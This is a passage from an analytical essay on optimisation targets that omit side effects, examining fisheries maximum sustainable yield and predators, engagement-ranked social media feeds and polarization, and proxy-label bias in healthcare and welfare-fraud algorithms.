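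Meeting the target therefore halves the amount of that fish available to its predators, and the formula has no term for this loss. It includes predators only as a fixed influence on r and K.

A smaller catch leaves many more fish in the sea. If the fleet catches fish at a rate F, the stock settles at K(1 − F/r) and the yearly catch is F times that. MSY requires F = r/2, or 0.2. Halving F to 0.1 gives a catch of 75,000 tonnes from a stock of 750,000. So the first 75,000 tonnes of catch reduce the predators' food by 250,000 tonnes, and the last 25,000 tonnes reduce it by another 250,000.

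Managers know that fish eat each other. Farcas and Rossberg (2016), in *Maximum sustainable yield from interacting fish stocks in an uncertain world*, note that US and EU fisheries laws acknowledge interactions between species but tend to play them down, and that these interactions have only a minor role in current practice. Where a manager leaves them out, the omission belongs to the third grade, a known harm left out of the model. In fisheries that meet their targets, the case easily passes the first three of the four tests. The fourth, which requires evidence that the fishing harmed the predators, is much harder to pass.

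### Why Newfoundland's cod does not count

The collapse of Newfoundland's cod, probably the best-known failure in fisheries management, is a case of managers missing their target. In the 1980s Canadian officials meant to let fleets take roughly a fifth of the cod each year. Government scientists overestimated the stock, partly because trawlers kept finding dense schools while total numbers fell, so the fleets took a much larger share than planned. The stock had almost disappeared by 1992, when the government closed the fishery.

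If the target was the yearly quota in tonnes, the fleets often came close to meeting it. But the case then fails the third test, because the damage was to the cod stock, the central variable in the scientists' model. The scientists included the stock but had the wrong value for it. On the other reading of the target, the case fails the second test.

### What food-web models predict

Most estimates of the harm to predators come from models of whole food webs. In one widely used program, Ecopath with Ecosim, a modeller divides the life in a region into groups, from plankton to whales, and enters each group's biomass, diet, growth and catch. Ecopath checks that the numbers balance, so that predators don't eat more than their prey can supply. Ecosim then simulates what happens over time:

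change in biomass = growth from food − losses to predators − catch − other deaths.

The modeller also sets how strongly each predator's feeding responds to changes in abundance, and can adjust these settings until the model reproduces past population changes. The crucial assumption is that a predator with less prey eats less and therefore becomes less common.

In *Possible ecosystem impacts of applying MSY policies from single-species assessment*, Walters, Christensen and colleagues (2005) used Ecosim models that they had fitted to long records from a wide variety of ecosystems. When they simulated fishing every species at its own MSY rate, the ecosystems generally deteriorated severely and lost top predators.

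Suppose a predator's growth rate is 0.05 a year for every 100,000 tonnes of prey above the first 200,000. With 1,000,000 tonnes of prey, its growth rate is 0.4, so its target fishing rate under the Schaefer model is 0.2. Another fleet then fishes the prey down to the prey's own target of 500,000 tonnes, and the predator's growth rate falls to 0.15. If the first fleet continues at 0.2, it removes predators faster than they can breed until none are left, even though both fleets followed the formula correctly. A new assessment could prevent this, but only if the managers noticed the lower growth rate in time.

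Leaving out the food web can also make the target wrong. BCcampus' *Tutorial* (2023), an Ecosim exercise for students, calculates maximum sustainable yield (MSY) for the species in a model called Anchovy Bay. The MSY for shrimp is 2.46 units if every other species is held at its starting abundance, but only 0.62 if the other species can respond, because animals that eat shrimp compete with the fishery. For cod the two values are almost the same, at 0.48 and 0.46. Farcas and Rossberg tested management plans on 37 simulated food webs, and most of the plans that accounted for interactions between species produced more fish than single-species plans.

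Smith, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Impacts of Fishing Low–Trophic Level Species on Marine Ecosystems*, used three types of model in five regions, including the North Sea and the waters off Peru and South Africa, so that the results would depend less on any one model's assumptions. They varied the fishing of one forage species or group at a time while holding all other fishing at current levels. Fishing at the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield reduced the forage fish's biomass by close to 60 percent and often had large effects on other groups. A lower rate, in most cases less than half as high, reduced the biomass by 25 percent and had much smaller effects on other groups. The catch at the lower rate was slightly less than 20 percent below the maximum sustainable yield.

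The effects varied greatly between species. Anchovy had a large effect off Peru, where it makes up as much as 35 percent of the biomass of all consumers, but a small one off California. Sandeels had the largest effect of any species tested in the North Sea. Seabirds and marine mammals lost more often than they gained, but most of the changes were small.

Kaplan, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Impacts of depleting forage species in the California Current*, found larger effects off California when they reduced forage fish as a group. When forage fish were at 40 percent of their unfished level, 20 to 50 percent of the other groups changed in abundance by more than a fifth, and some of these increased. The difference from Smith and colleagues' result for anchovy is probably because predators can replace one missing forage species with another, but have fewer options when all of them decline.

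The Lenfest Forage Fish Task Force, a panel of 13 scientists, drew on models of this kind in 2012 when it recommended that most forage fisheries then considered well managed should fish at half the MSY rate.

### Sandeels, terns and kittiwakes

In Shetland, Arctic terns and kittiwakes feed sandeels to their chicks. Richerson, Levin and Mangel (2010), in *Accounting for indirect effects and non-commensurate values in ecosystem based fishery management*, combined a model of the sandeel stock with field data on how many chicks the birds raised when the stock was large or small. With B as the sandeel biomass in tonnes, the data gave

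kittiwake chicks per pair = 0.3467 ln(B) − 2.9341

tern chicks per nest = 0.000004B − 0.0659.

By these formulas, kittiwakes raise about 0.24 fewer chicks per pair when the sandeel stock halves, whatever its starting size. Terns raise 0.1 fewer chicks per nest for every 25,000 tonnes the stock falls, and none when it is below about 16,500 tonnes.

In the model, fishing at the MSY rate reduced the sandeels to about 40 percent of their unfished biomass. Kittiwakes raised about three quarters as many chicks as they would have without fishing, and terns only about 25 or 30 percent as many (the paper gives both figures). Giving up 20 percent of the catch increased chick production to about 55 percent of the unfished level for terns and about 85 percent for kittiwakes.

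These results concern chicks. Both species live for many years, so one bad season has little effect on the number of adults, though a long run of bad seasons would have a much larger effect. The formulas also come from comparing years, and whatever made sandeels scarce in a given year, such as a change in the sea, may have affected the birds in other ways.

Calculating a harm ratio would require a common unit for chicks and tonnes of fish. Richerson and colleagues expressed each as a share of its maximum and then weighted it. They point out that the weights can't be determined scientifically. The 20 percent cut is the best choice for someone who gives the birds a weight of about 0.7 and the catch 0.3. The same modelled loss of chicks could therefore produce a harm ratio above or below 1, depending on how much people value terns.

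### Looking for the effect in population records

Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues (2017), in *When does fishing forage species affect their predators?*, objected that food-web models assume the link between prey and predators that they are supposed to measure. They looked for that link in records of real populations. For 11 forage species in US waters, including squid, they found 203 cases in which one species made up more than a fifth of a predator's diet. In 50 of these, records of the predator and the prey covered the same years.

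They then tested whether predators grew faster when there was more prey. The relationship was positive in only half of the 50 cases and statistically significant in four. Chance alone would produce one or two significant positive results in 50 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold.

Hilborn and colleagues offer several plausible reasons why fishing for forage fish may have little effect on their predators. Predators can switch to other prey, and many eat fish too small for the fishery. Striped bass in Massachusetts ate menhaden averaging 8.4 cm long, while the fishery caught menhaden averaging 28 cm. If the number of young fish depends mainly on ocean conditions, as it seemed to for several of the species they studied, catching the adults takes little food from the bass. Forage fish numbers also fluctuate greatly without any fishing. In one model of Pacific sardine, the chance that brown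 pelicans would fall below half the number their habitat could support was 5.3 percent with fishing and 4.5 percent without.

However, the records don't rule out substantial effects. The margins of error were often wide, and in nearly half of the cases they included a fairly strong benefit from extra prey. Some predators were also recovering from other harms. Brown pelicans, for instance, were increasing after the US restricted DDT, and that recovery could hide harm from fishing.

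Free, Jensen and Hilborn (2021), in *Evaluating impacts of forage fish abundance on marine predators*, ran a stronger test on 45 predator populations in five regions: 28 of fish, 10 of seabirds and 7 of marine mammals. They fitted a more flexible version of Schaefer's model to each population and multiplied the population's growth by exp(θ × prey), with prey measured in standard deviations from its average. A θ of 0.25 means that one standard deviation more prey raises the predator's growth by roughly a quarter.

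Having more prey significantly helped 6 of the 45 predator populations (13 percent) and appeared to harm 7. Sea temperature explained the predators' growth better than prey did. To check whether the method was too weak to detect effects, Free and colleagues applied it to simulated populations. It detected 77 percent of effects with a θ of 0.25, even with the highest level of random variation they tried. If all 45 real populations had responded that strongly, the method should have detected the effect in about 35 of them.

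This is good evidence against a strong effect on most predators, but the seven apparent harms suggest a problem with the method, because extra food rarely harms a predator directly. Free and colleagues suggest that recovering predators may have reduced their prey by eating them, so that prey numbers fell as predator numbers rose. The same process could have hidden real benefits in other populations. The simulations could not reveal this because they used historical prey numbers, which the simulated predators did not affect. The simulations also assumed that the recorded prey was the prey that mattered to the predator.

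### The task force's reply

The task force's members, Pikitch, Boersma and colleagues, answered the 2017 paper in a letter, *The strong connection between forage fish and their predators*. They agreed that managers should tailor their rules to each species and ecosystem where possible. But they accused Hilborn and colleagues of mischaracterizing the task force's report, choosing cases that don't represent forage fish in general, and making claims that their results did not fully support.

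The task force objected, among other things, that US fisheries are better managed than the global average. Hilborn's group replied that most of its own criticisms of the models concerned biology, such as the sizes of fish that predators eat, and would apply however well a fishery was managed (statement reposted by the California Wetfish Producers Association as *Authors of New Research on Forage Fish Respond to Critiques*, 2017).

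That defends the criticism of the models, but it doesn't solve the problem with the population records. If managers kept forage fish fairly plentiful, the records would contain few years in which predators went hungry. Free and colleagues acknowledge that more prey must help predators when prey is below some threshold, and suggest that good management may have kept the stocks in their five regions above it. The records therefore provide little evidence of what happens when fishing reduces a forage stock much further.

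Both sides had funding from organizations with an interest in the subject. Donations from 27 fishing groups and companies supported Hilborn and two of his co-authors. The Lenfest Ocean Program, which pays for research on marine conservation, backed the task force and partly funded the Shetland study.

### Food close to the nest

A count of the whole stock can miss a local shortage. Northern fur seals on St. George Island in the Bering Sea eat pollock. The total pollock stock stayed fairly stable, but pollock became scarcer near the island, and Free and colleagues report that the seals spent more energy finding food, produced less milk and bred less successfully. In their statistical results, abundant prey appeared to harm this population more than it harmed any other.

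Similarly, Hilborn and colleagues cite a model that attributes the decline of South Africa's Robben Island penguin colony mainly to a change in where sardines lived, and much less to the total number of sardines. This weakens the case for a lower catch across the whole stock, but fishing close to a colony could still harm it. From 2008, South Africa tested this by alternately closing and opening the waters around several penguin islands to fishing. An international panel concluded in 2023 that the closures probably raised the penguins' annual population growth rate by about one percentage point, which was small compared with the colonies' rate of decline.

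Morten Frederiksen and colleagues found that kittiwakes near the sandeel fishing grounds off eastern Scotland bred less successfully while the fishery was open, but that several diving seabirds were not clearly affected. Kittiwakes feed only near the surface, so they have fewer ways to reach the remaining fish. Great skuas in the North Sea, by contrast, switched to other prey when sandeels declined.

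In 2024 the UK closed the English part of the North Sea and all Scottish waters to sandeel fishing. This should eventually provide a much larger test, but bird flu killed many seabirds in the preceding years, so it will be harder to tell how much of any recovery is due to the extra fish.

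## Measuring what engagement-ranked feeds do to polarization and wellbeing

Social media is easier to study than a fishery, because a researcher can change the feeds of randomly chosen users and leave everyone else's alone. Several teams have done this with hundreds or thousands of users. Their results seem contradictory at first, partly because people confuse three questions: what ranking shows users, how ranking affects them, and how using the platform at all affects them.

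Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking: they order posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share or keep watching. Critics worry that this lowers wellbeing and increases affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other.

### How a feed scores a post

For each post that could appear, a model predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

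score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Posts with higher scores go nearer the top. In 2023, Twitter, now called X, became the first major platform to publish the weights behind its scores, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* An analysis quoted by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* found that a reply at the time counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes. X has since published newer code. JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predicted actions in that code and gives the weights as 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply.

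Suppose X could show a user either a photo of a new library or a post insulting the party she votes for. She has a 20 percent chance of liking the photo and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. For the insult, the chances are 2 percent and 4 percent, and any reply would be angry. Using only these two actions, the scores are

photo: 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15

insult: 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.21

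The formula ranks the insult above the photo, although she is ten times as likely to like the photo. It counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one.

Other terms can reverse the result. X gives a predicted report a weight of −234, so a 1 in 2,000 chance that she reports the insult would lower its score to 0.09. X also recently added 15 to the reply weight for original posts by people who follow each other, so the photo would score 0.30 if a friend had posted it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users in August 2026 that the reply prediction had been the largest source of "ragebait" and that this change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier called the change a 15-fold boost, but it raised the weight from 5 to 20, which is a fourfold increase.

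The formula includes some signs of displeasure, but it has no term for how the user feels about the other political party or after an hour of scrolling. Engagement ranking has an explicit target and usually meets it, as the experiments below confirm. Critics have warned about the side effects for years, so any harm belongs to at least the second grade of omission. The fourth test, showing that ranking caused the harm, is harder to pass.

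### What ranking shows people

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the ten posts that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest for each of 806 users, and the ten newest posts from accounts each user followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). When the users rated the posts, they found anger in 62 percent of the political posts that the algorithm chose and 52 percent of those in the chronological set. They found hostility toward the other political side in 46 percent and 38 percent, respectively.

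William Brady and colleagues found larger differences on Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US election and published the results in *Nature* in May 2026. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement-ranked feed contained roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more afterwards. These increases are relative, so if such content made up 10 percent of the chronological feed, it would have made up about 14 percent of the engagement-ranked feed before the election and 18 percent afterwards. The researchers built the engagement algorithm themselves, to imitate those on larger platforms.

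In Milli and colleagues' data, posts from the other side made up 16 percent of the political posts the algorithm chose, compared with 11 percent in the chronological set, so the algorithm didn't confine users to posts from people who agreed with them. Hostile posts from opponents may be what holds people's attention.

The algorithm's choices only partly matched what users said they wanted. Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see more posts like each one they were shown. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political choices less, by 0.18. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, in which posts that clashed with users' stated values were more likely to reach their algorithmic feeds than posts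 that matched them. Replies were 6.8 percent of the interactions in that study, but the algorithm seemed to learn disproportionately from them.

The evidence that ranking promotes political and angry posts is therefore fairly good, at least on Twitter and Bluesky, but it is less clear why. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) includes an exploratory analysis of X in 2024, in which political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking may therefore promote hostile posts partly because it promotes political posts in general.

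### What ranking does to political attitudes

The largest experiments took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta let academics alter the feeds of consenting users. Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and randomly assigned some users on each platform a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw different content, but the researchers found no significant change in affective polarization or other political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources had the same result. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its standard algorithm around the election, so the comparison group may have had a tamer feed than usual.

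There is another reason turning an algorithm off might do nothing. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some participants were already using the chronological feed, so the experiment could test turning the algorithm on as well as off.

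Turning on the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. The share of people who thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable rose from 19.6 to 25.2 percent. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People switched to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists, whose posts they would have kept seeing if they had switched back. This may explain the difference, but the people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence for reasons the survey did not record.

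Neither change altered affective polarization. This is compatible with the shift in opinions, since people can become more conservative without disliking the other party more. The shift is hard to put into a harm ratio, because whether it counts as a harm or a benefit depends on one's politics, and a different owner might run an algorithm that pushes opinion the other way.

Two other experiments did change affective polarization, by targeting the content thought to cause it. Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and used a browser extension to reorder their feeds. A language model flagged posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or hostility to the other party. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent seven days moving these posts down for some users and adding more of them for others.

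Users who saw fewer flagged posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, and users who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Both 95 percent confidence intervals barely exclude zero; the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. The effects were about the same size, which is a little surprising because the extension cut exposure by 91 percent in one experiment but raised it by only 23 percent in the other. With intervals this wide, the similarity could easily be chance.

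In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either to keep their normal feeds or to get one of five alternatives. One moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults down, while another added news from reliable outlets. Averaged across all five, the new feeds reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feeling-thermometer ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler toward their own side.

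This result is fragile as well. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and the average effect was significant at the 5 percent level but not the 1 percent level, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice the estimate. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary by the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own organizers, reports that short surveys inside the feeds found no effect. But all five alternatives moved the index in the same direction, which makes a chance result less likely.

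| Experiment | What researchers compared | Users | Length | Result for polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Algorithmic and chronological feeds | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | No significant change |
| Milli and colleagues | Ten top-ranked and ten newest posts | 806 | Immediate reactions | Out-group feelings 0.17 standard deviations worse after ranked posts |
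| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic and chronological feeds | 4,965 | 7 weeks | No significant change |
| Brady and colleagues | Engagement-ranked, chronological and less extreme feeds | 2,000 | 8 weeks | Users saw their network as more hostile to the other side |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts and the normal feed | 1,256 | 7 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder |
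| Stray and colleagues | Five redesigned feeds and the normal feed | 9,386 | 6 months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

The results depend heavily on the baseline, as the harm ratio for diclofenac did. Compared with a chronological feed, engagement ranking made people feel worse about the other side immediately after reading the posts, but it did not measurably change their general feelings over weeks or months. Compared with a feed designed to reduce hostility, engagement ranking left people slightly more polarized. A chronological feed still contains plenty of hostile posts, so it may simply be a poor alternative.

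### What ranking and platforms do to wellbeing

None of the longer ranking experiments that measured wellbeing found an effect on it. The five alternative feeds made no detectable difference to wellbeing over six months, although users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Piccardi and colleagues found that users who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale when surveyed in the feed. The difference had disappeared when users were surveyed after the experiment.

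A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected a plausible effect. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, turning the algorithm on lowered wellbeing by a statistically insignificant 0.033 standard deviations. The published p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from an improvement of about 0.04 to a decline of about 0.10. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a harm as large as the ones researchers have found from using Facebook at all.

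Those larger estimates of harm come mostly from experiments that paid people to quit temporarily. Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied more than 2,700 Facebook users and had some of them deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivating improved wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations. In an experiment with more than 35,000 users before the 2020 election, six weeks without Facebook improved an index of emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.04. Participants knew that they had quit, so some of the improvement may reflect what they expected to feel. Quitting Facebook also reduced political polarization in 2018, mostly in opinions on issues, but quitting had almost no effect on polarization in the 2020 experiment.

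Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used a natural experiment. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, so they could compare changes in students' mental health at 775 colleges that got access at different times. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, apparently because students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

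Neither kind of study isolates the effect of ranking. People who deactivate an account lose the ranked feed along with their friends' photos, private messages and an hour a day of scrolling. The college study cannot measure that effect, because Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006, when nearly all of those colleges already had access. Students in 2005 mostly looked up one another's profiles.

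The harm from ranking can also exceed the effect of quitting, because quitting removes the platform's benefits along with its harms. Suppose contact with friends on the platform raises a user's wellbeing by 0.10 standard deviations and ranking lowers it by 0.16. Quitting would then improve wellbeing by only 0.06, less than half the harm from ranking.

Averages can hide serious harm to a few people too. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which users said that recommended posts had triggered or worsened mental health problems, and others in which recommendations gave people support and good advice. If ranking lowered wellbeing by half a standard deviation for 2 percent of users and did nothing to the rest, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. None of the experiments described here could reliably detect that. Researchers would have to recruit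 vulnerable users, such as people with eating disorders, and measure the effect on them separately.

### Why experiments on individuals can understate the effect

When researchers change one person's feed, the people who write the posts don't change what they post. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians, journalists and influencers would probably learn what the new formula rewarded and post more of it. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this effect on what gets posted could be serious even if ranking has little direct effect on readers' beliefs. The control group, and usually the treatment group too, sees posts that creators have already adapted to engagement ranking. The harm from that adaptation affects both groups and cancels out of the comparison, just as the bat study would have missed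 the harm from an insecticide used everywhere.

Friends are another source of error. A browser extension that hid toxic posts for six weeks also made users' own posts less toxic, in an experiment that Stalinski reports in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. Their friends would then have seen a little less toxicity, even without the extension. Suppose each unit of change in people's attitudes produces a further k units of change in others through what they post. The effect of treating everyone would be

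total effect = d / (1 − k),

where d is the effect on one treated person. With d at 0.027 standard deviations and k at 0.3, the total would be 0.039. Nobody has measured k for polarization, so this is only an illustration.

The extensions also worked only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones. If desktops accounted for a third of participants' use and the effect grew in proportion to exposure, changing the feed on every device would triple the effect.

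These arguments all imply that a platform-wide change would have a larger effect, but the evidence for them is mixed. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking made moral and emotional political posts seem more common than they were, and this was linked to participants' intentions to write more such posts. On Bluesky, however, the engagement-ranked feed did not significantly change what real users posted, liked or shared over eight weeks. Stalinski also found that people who saw less toxicity spent more time on platforms that the extension did not alter. I expect individual experiments understate the effect on polarization, but I see no good basis for saying by how much.

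### Why observational claims can overstate it

Simply comparing heavy and light users, or people with different kinds of feed, mixes the effect of the feed with differences between the people, because they choose their own platforms and settings. Before Gauthier and colleagues assigned any feeds, 63 percent of the users on X's chronological feed had a college education, compared with 56 percent on the algorithmic one. The chronological group was also slightly older and used X more often for news.

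To account for differences between people who use a feed and people who don't, researchers often match each user with a similar non-user. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026) does this to study whether algorithmic feeds change how people write. Matching removes differences that the researchers recorded, but not unrecorded ones such as a recent breakup or a growing obsession with politics.

Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues surveyed Twitter users repeatedly during the day and found that Twitter use was associated with lower wellbeing and greater polarization. But the cause may also run the other way, since people may open Twitter because they are already bored or angry. Following the same person over time accounts for stable differences between people, but not for temporary changes in mood.

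The long rise in American polarization is weak evidence that feeds increase polarization, for a similar reason. Affective polarization has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over roughly four decades, well over half of them before ranked feeds were common. In 2017, Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that polarization had risen most among older Americans, the group least likely to use social media. Feeds could still have contributed, but something else clearly drove much of the increase.

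### What 1.5 degrees means for a whole country

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations would be too small to notice in any one person. But suppose that polarization among a country's 150 million users follows a bell curve, and that the top 10 percent count as "highly polarized". If everyone moved down by 0.027 standard deviations, the share above the original cutoff would fall to about 9.5 percent, or roughly 700,000 fewer highly polarized people.

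This calculation is a reason not to dismiss the effect just because it is small on average, but it doesn't show that ranking has made 700,000 people highly polarized. It assumes that everyone moves by the same amount, and the experiment did not test whether people near the threshold moved at all. With statistical uncertainty alone, the number could be anywhere from almost none to about 1.4 million. It is also based on how much five redesigned feeds improved on the current ones, so it doesn't measure the harm of ranking compared with a chronological feed.

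Stray and colleagues instead compare the reduction with the yearly rise in polarization. At 0.6 degrees a year, a reduction of 1.5 degrees equals about two and a half years of that rise. The arithmetic is right, but the reduction would probably happen only once, since they think six months was long enough for users to settle into the new feeds. They also found no effect on support for partisan violence. Counting fewer attacks or a healthier democracy among the benefits would require separate evidence that slightly warmer feelings toward the other party lead to them.

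## Auditing algorithms that allocate care and benefits by a proxy

Hospitals, schools and welfare offices use algorithms to decide whom to help and whom to investigate. Often they have no record of what they want to predict, such as how much care a patient will need, so developers train the algorithm on something they do record, such as how much the patient will cost. Researchers call this stand-in a proxy label. It can mislead much as a surrogate endpoint can in a drug trial.

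### Two equally sick patients

Suppose Anna and Ben each have four chronic conditions, and proper treatment costs $2,500 a year per condition. Anna gets all the care she needs, which costs $10,000. Ben lives far from a clinic and gets only 60 percent of the care he needs, so his care costs $6,000. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will predict $10,000 for Anna and $6,000 for Ben. If the hospital offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, Anna qualifies and Ben doesn't. Carla, who has three conditions and gets full care for $7,500, also ranks above Ben. At his level of care, Ben would need six conditions to qualify, compared with four for someone who gets full care.

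Predicting cost more accurately can make this worse. A cruder algorithm that couldn't tell Anna and Ben apart would predict their average, $8,000, for both, and at least rank them equally. If the developers added Ben's distance from the clinic, its cost predictions would improve and Ben would drop down the list. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs matters for a well-known score that US health systems use to select patients for extra care.

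### A care program that ranked patients by cost

Many US health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. They use commercial algorithms to choose the patients, and by industry estimates these algorithms score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the scores from one of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

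The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrollment if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The algorithm did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, care for Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and care for White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors reduce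 the care Black patients get.

The most quoted result comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. But the simulation used the number of conditions each patient turned out to have, which no algorithm can know in advance.

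A retraining experiment gives a more realistic estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on two thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each algorithm scored at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
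| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the algorithm's target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it selected. That group accounted for about 40 percent more of the illness and about a quarter less of the cost than the group selected using total cost.

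Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, whereas 18.3 percent would have been if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The case passes the four tests because the algorithm met its target of predicting cost and the harm came from untreated illness, which the label left out. The omission falls between the first and second grades. Researchers had known for about two decades that Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, but the manufacturer seems not to have connected this with its score until Obermeyer and colleagues contacted it.

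We can't calculate a harm ratio, because the study measured who got into the program but not its effect on them. In a randomized trial reported in 2020, a somewhat similar program in Camden, New Jersey, did not reduce hospital readmissions. Being left out of care management does little harm if it doesn't help patients much.

### What has happened since 2019

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to try a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

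That was an experiment, and the 2019 paper mentions only a goal of adding improvements to the product. Later re-analyses use public data, so they can't show whether hospitals received an improved version. Cost was the standard label across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

Researchers have since developed audits that need less data and give more detail. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased of the three labels from only 1,024 patients.

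Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, audited the cost score again using synthetic records that Obermeyer's team released in place of the confidential ones. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35, almost exactly the observed average of 1.36.

They then grouped the records by medical history. In the sickest group, which held a third of the records, the score predicted 0.78 conditions too few, while in the four healthier groups it predicted too many. The sickest group contained 49 percent of Black patients' records and 33 percent of White patients'. There, the score underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. Black patients were therefore at a disadvantage both because a larger share of their records fell in the sickest group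 and because the score underestimated their illness more than that of White patients with similar histories.

Modenesi and colleagues also trained their own models. Switching from a cost label to a health label reduced the overall gap between Black and White patients from about 0.60 conditions to 0.13. The cost-trained model overestimated women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's, which an audit of race alone would have missed. These figures come from synthetic data, which may not match the original patients exactly.

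### Welfare-fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam used an algorithm from 2017 to 2021 to choose about 1,000 welfare recipients a year for fraud investigations. The city trained it on past investigations and gave honest mistakes the same label as deliberate fraud. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and found that it gave higher risk scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch.

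But the city's evaluation found the model only 50 percent more accurate than choosing people at random. If random checks found violations in 10 percent of cases, the model would find them in 15 percent. The model therefore met its target weakly at best. The case also fails the fourth test, because Lighthouse Reports had no data on how often each group broke the rules and so couldn't tell whether the higher scores were mistaken.

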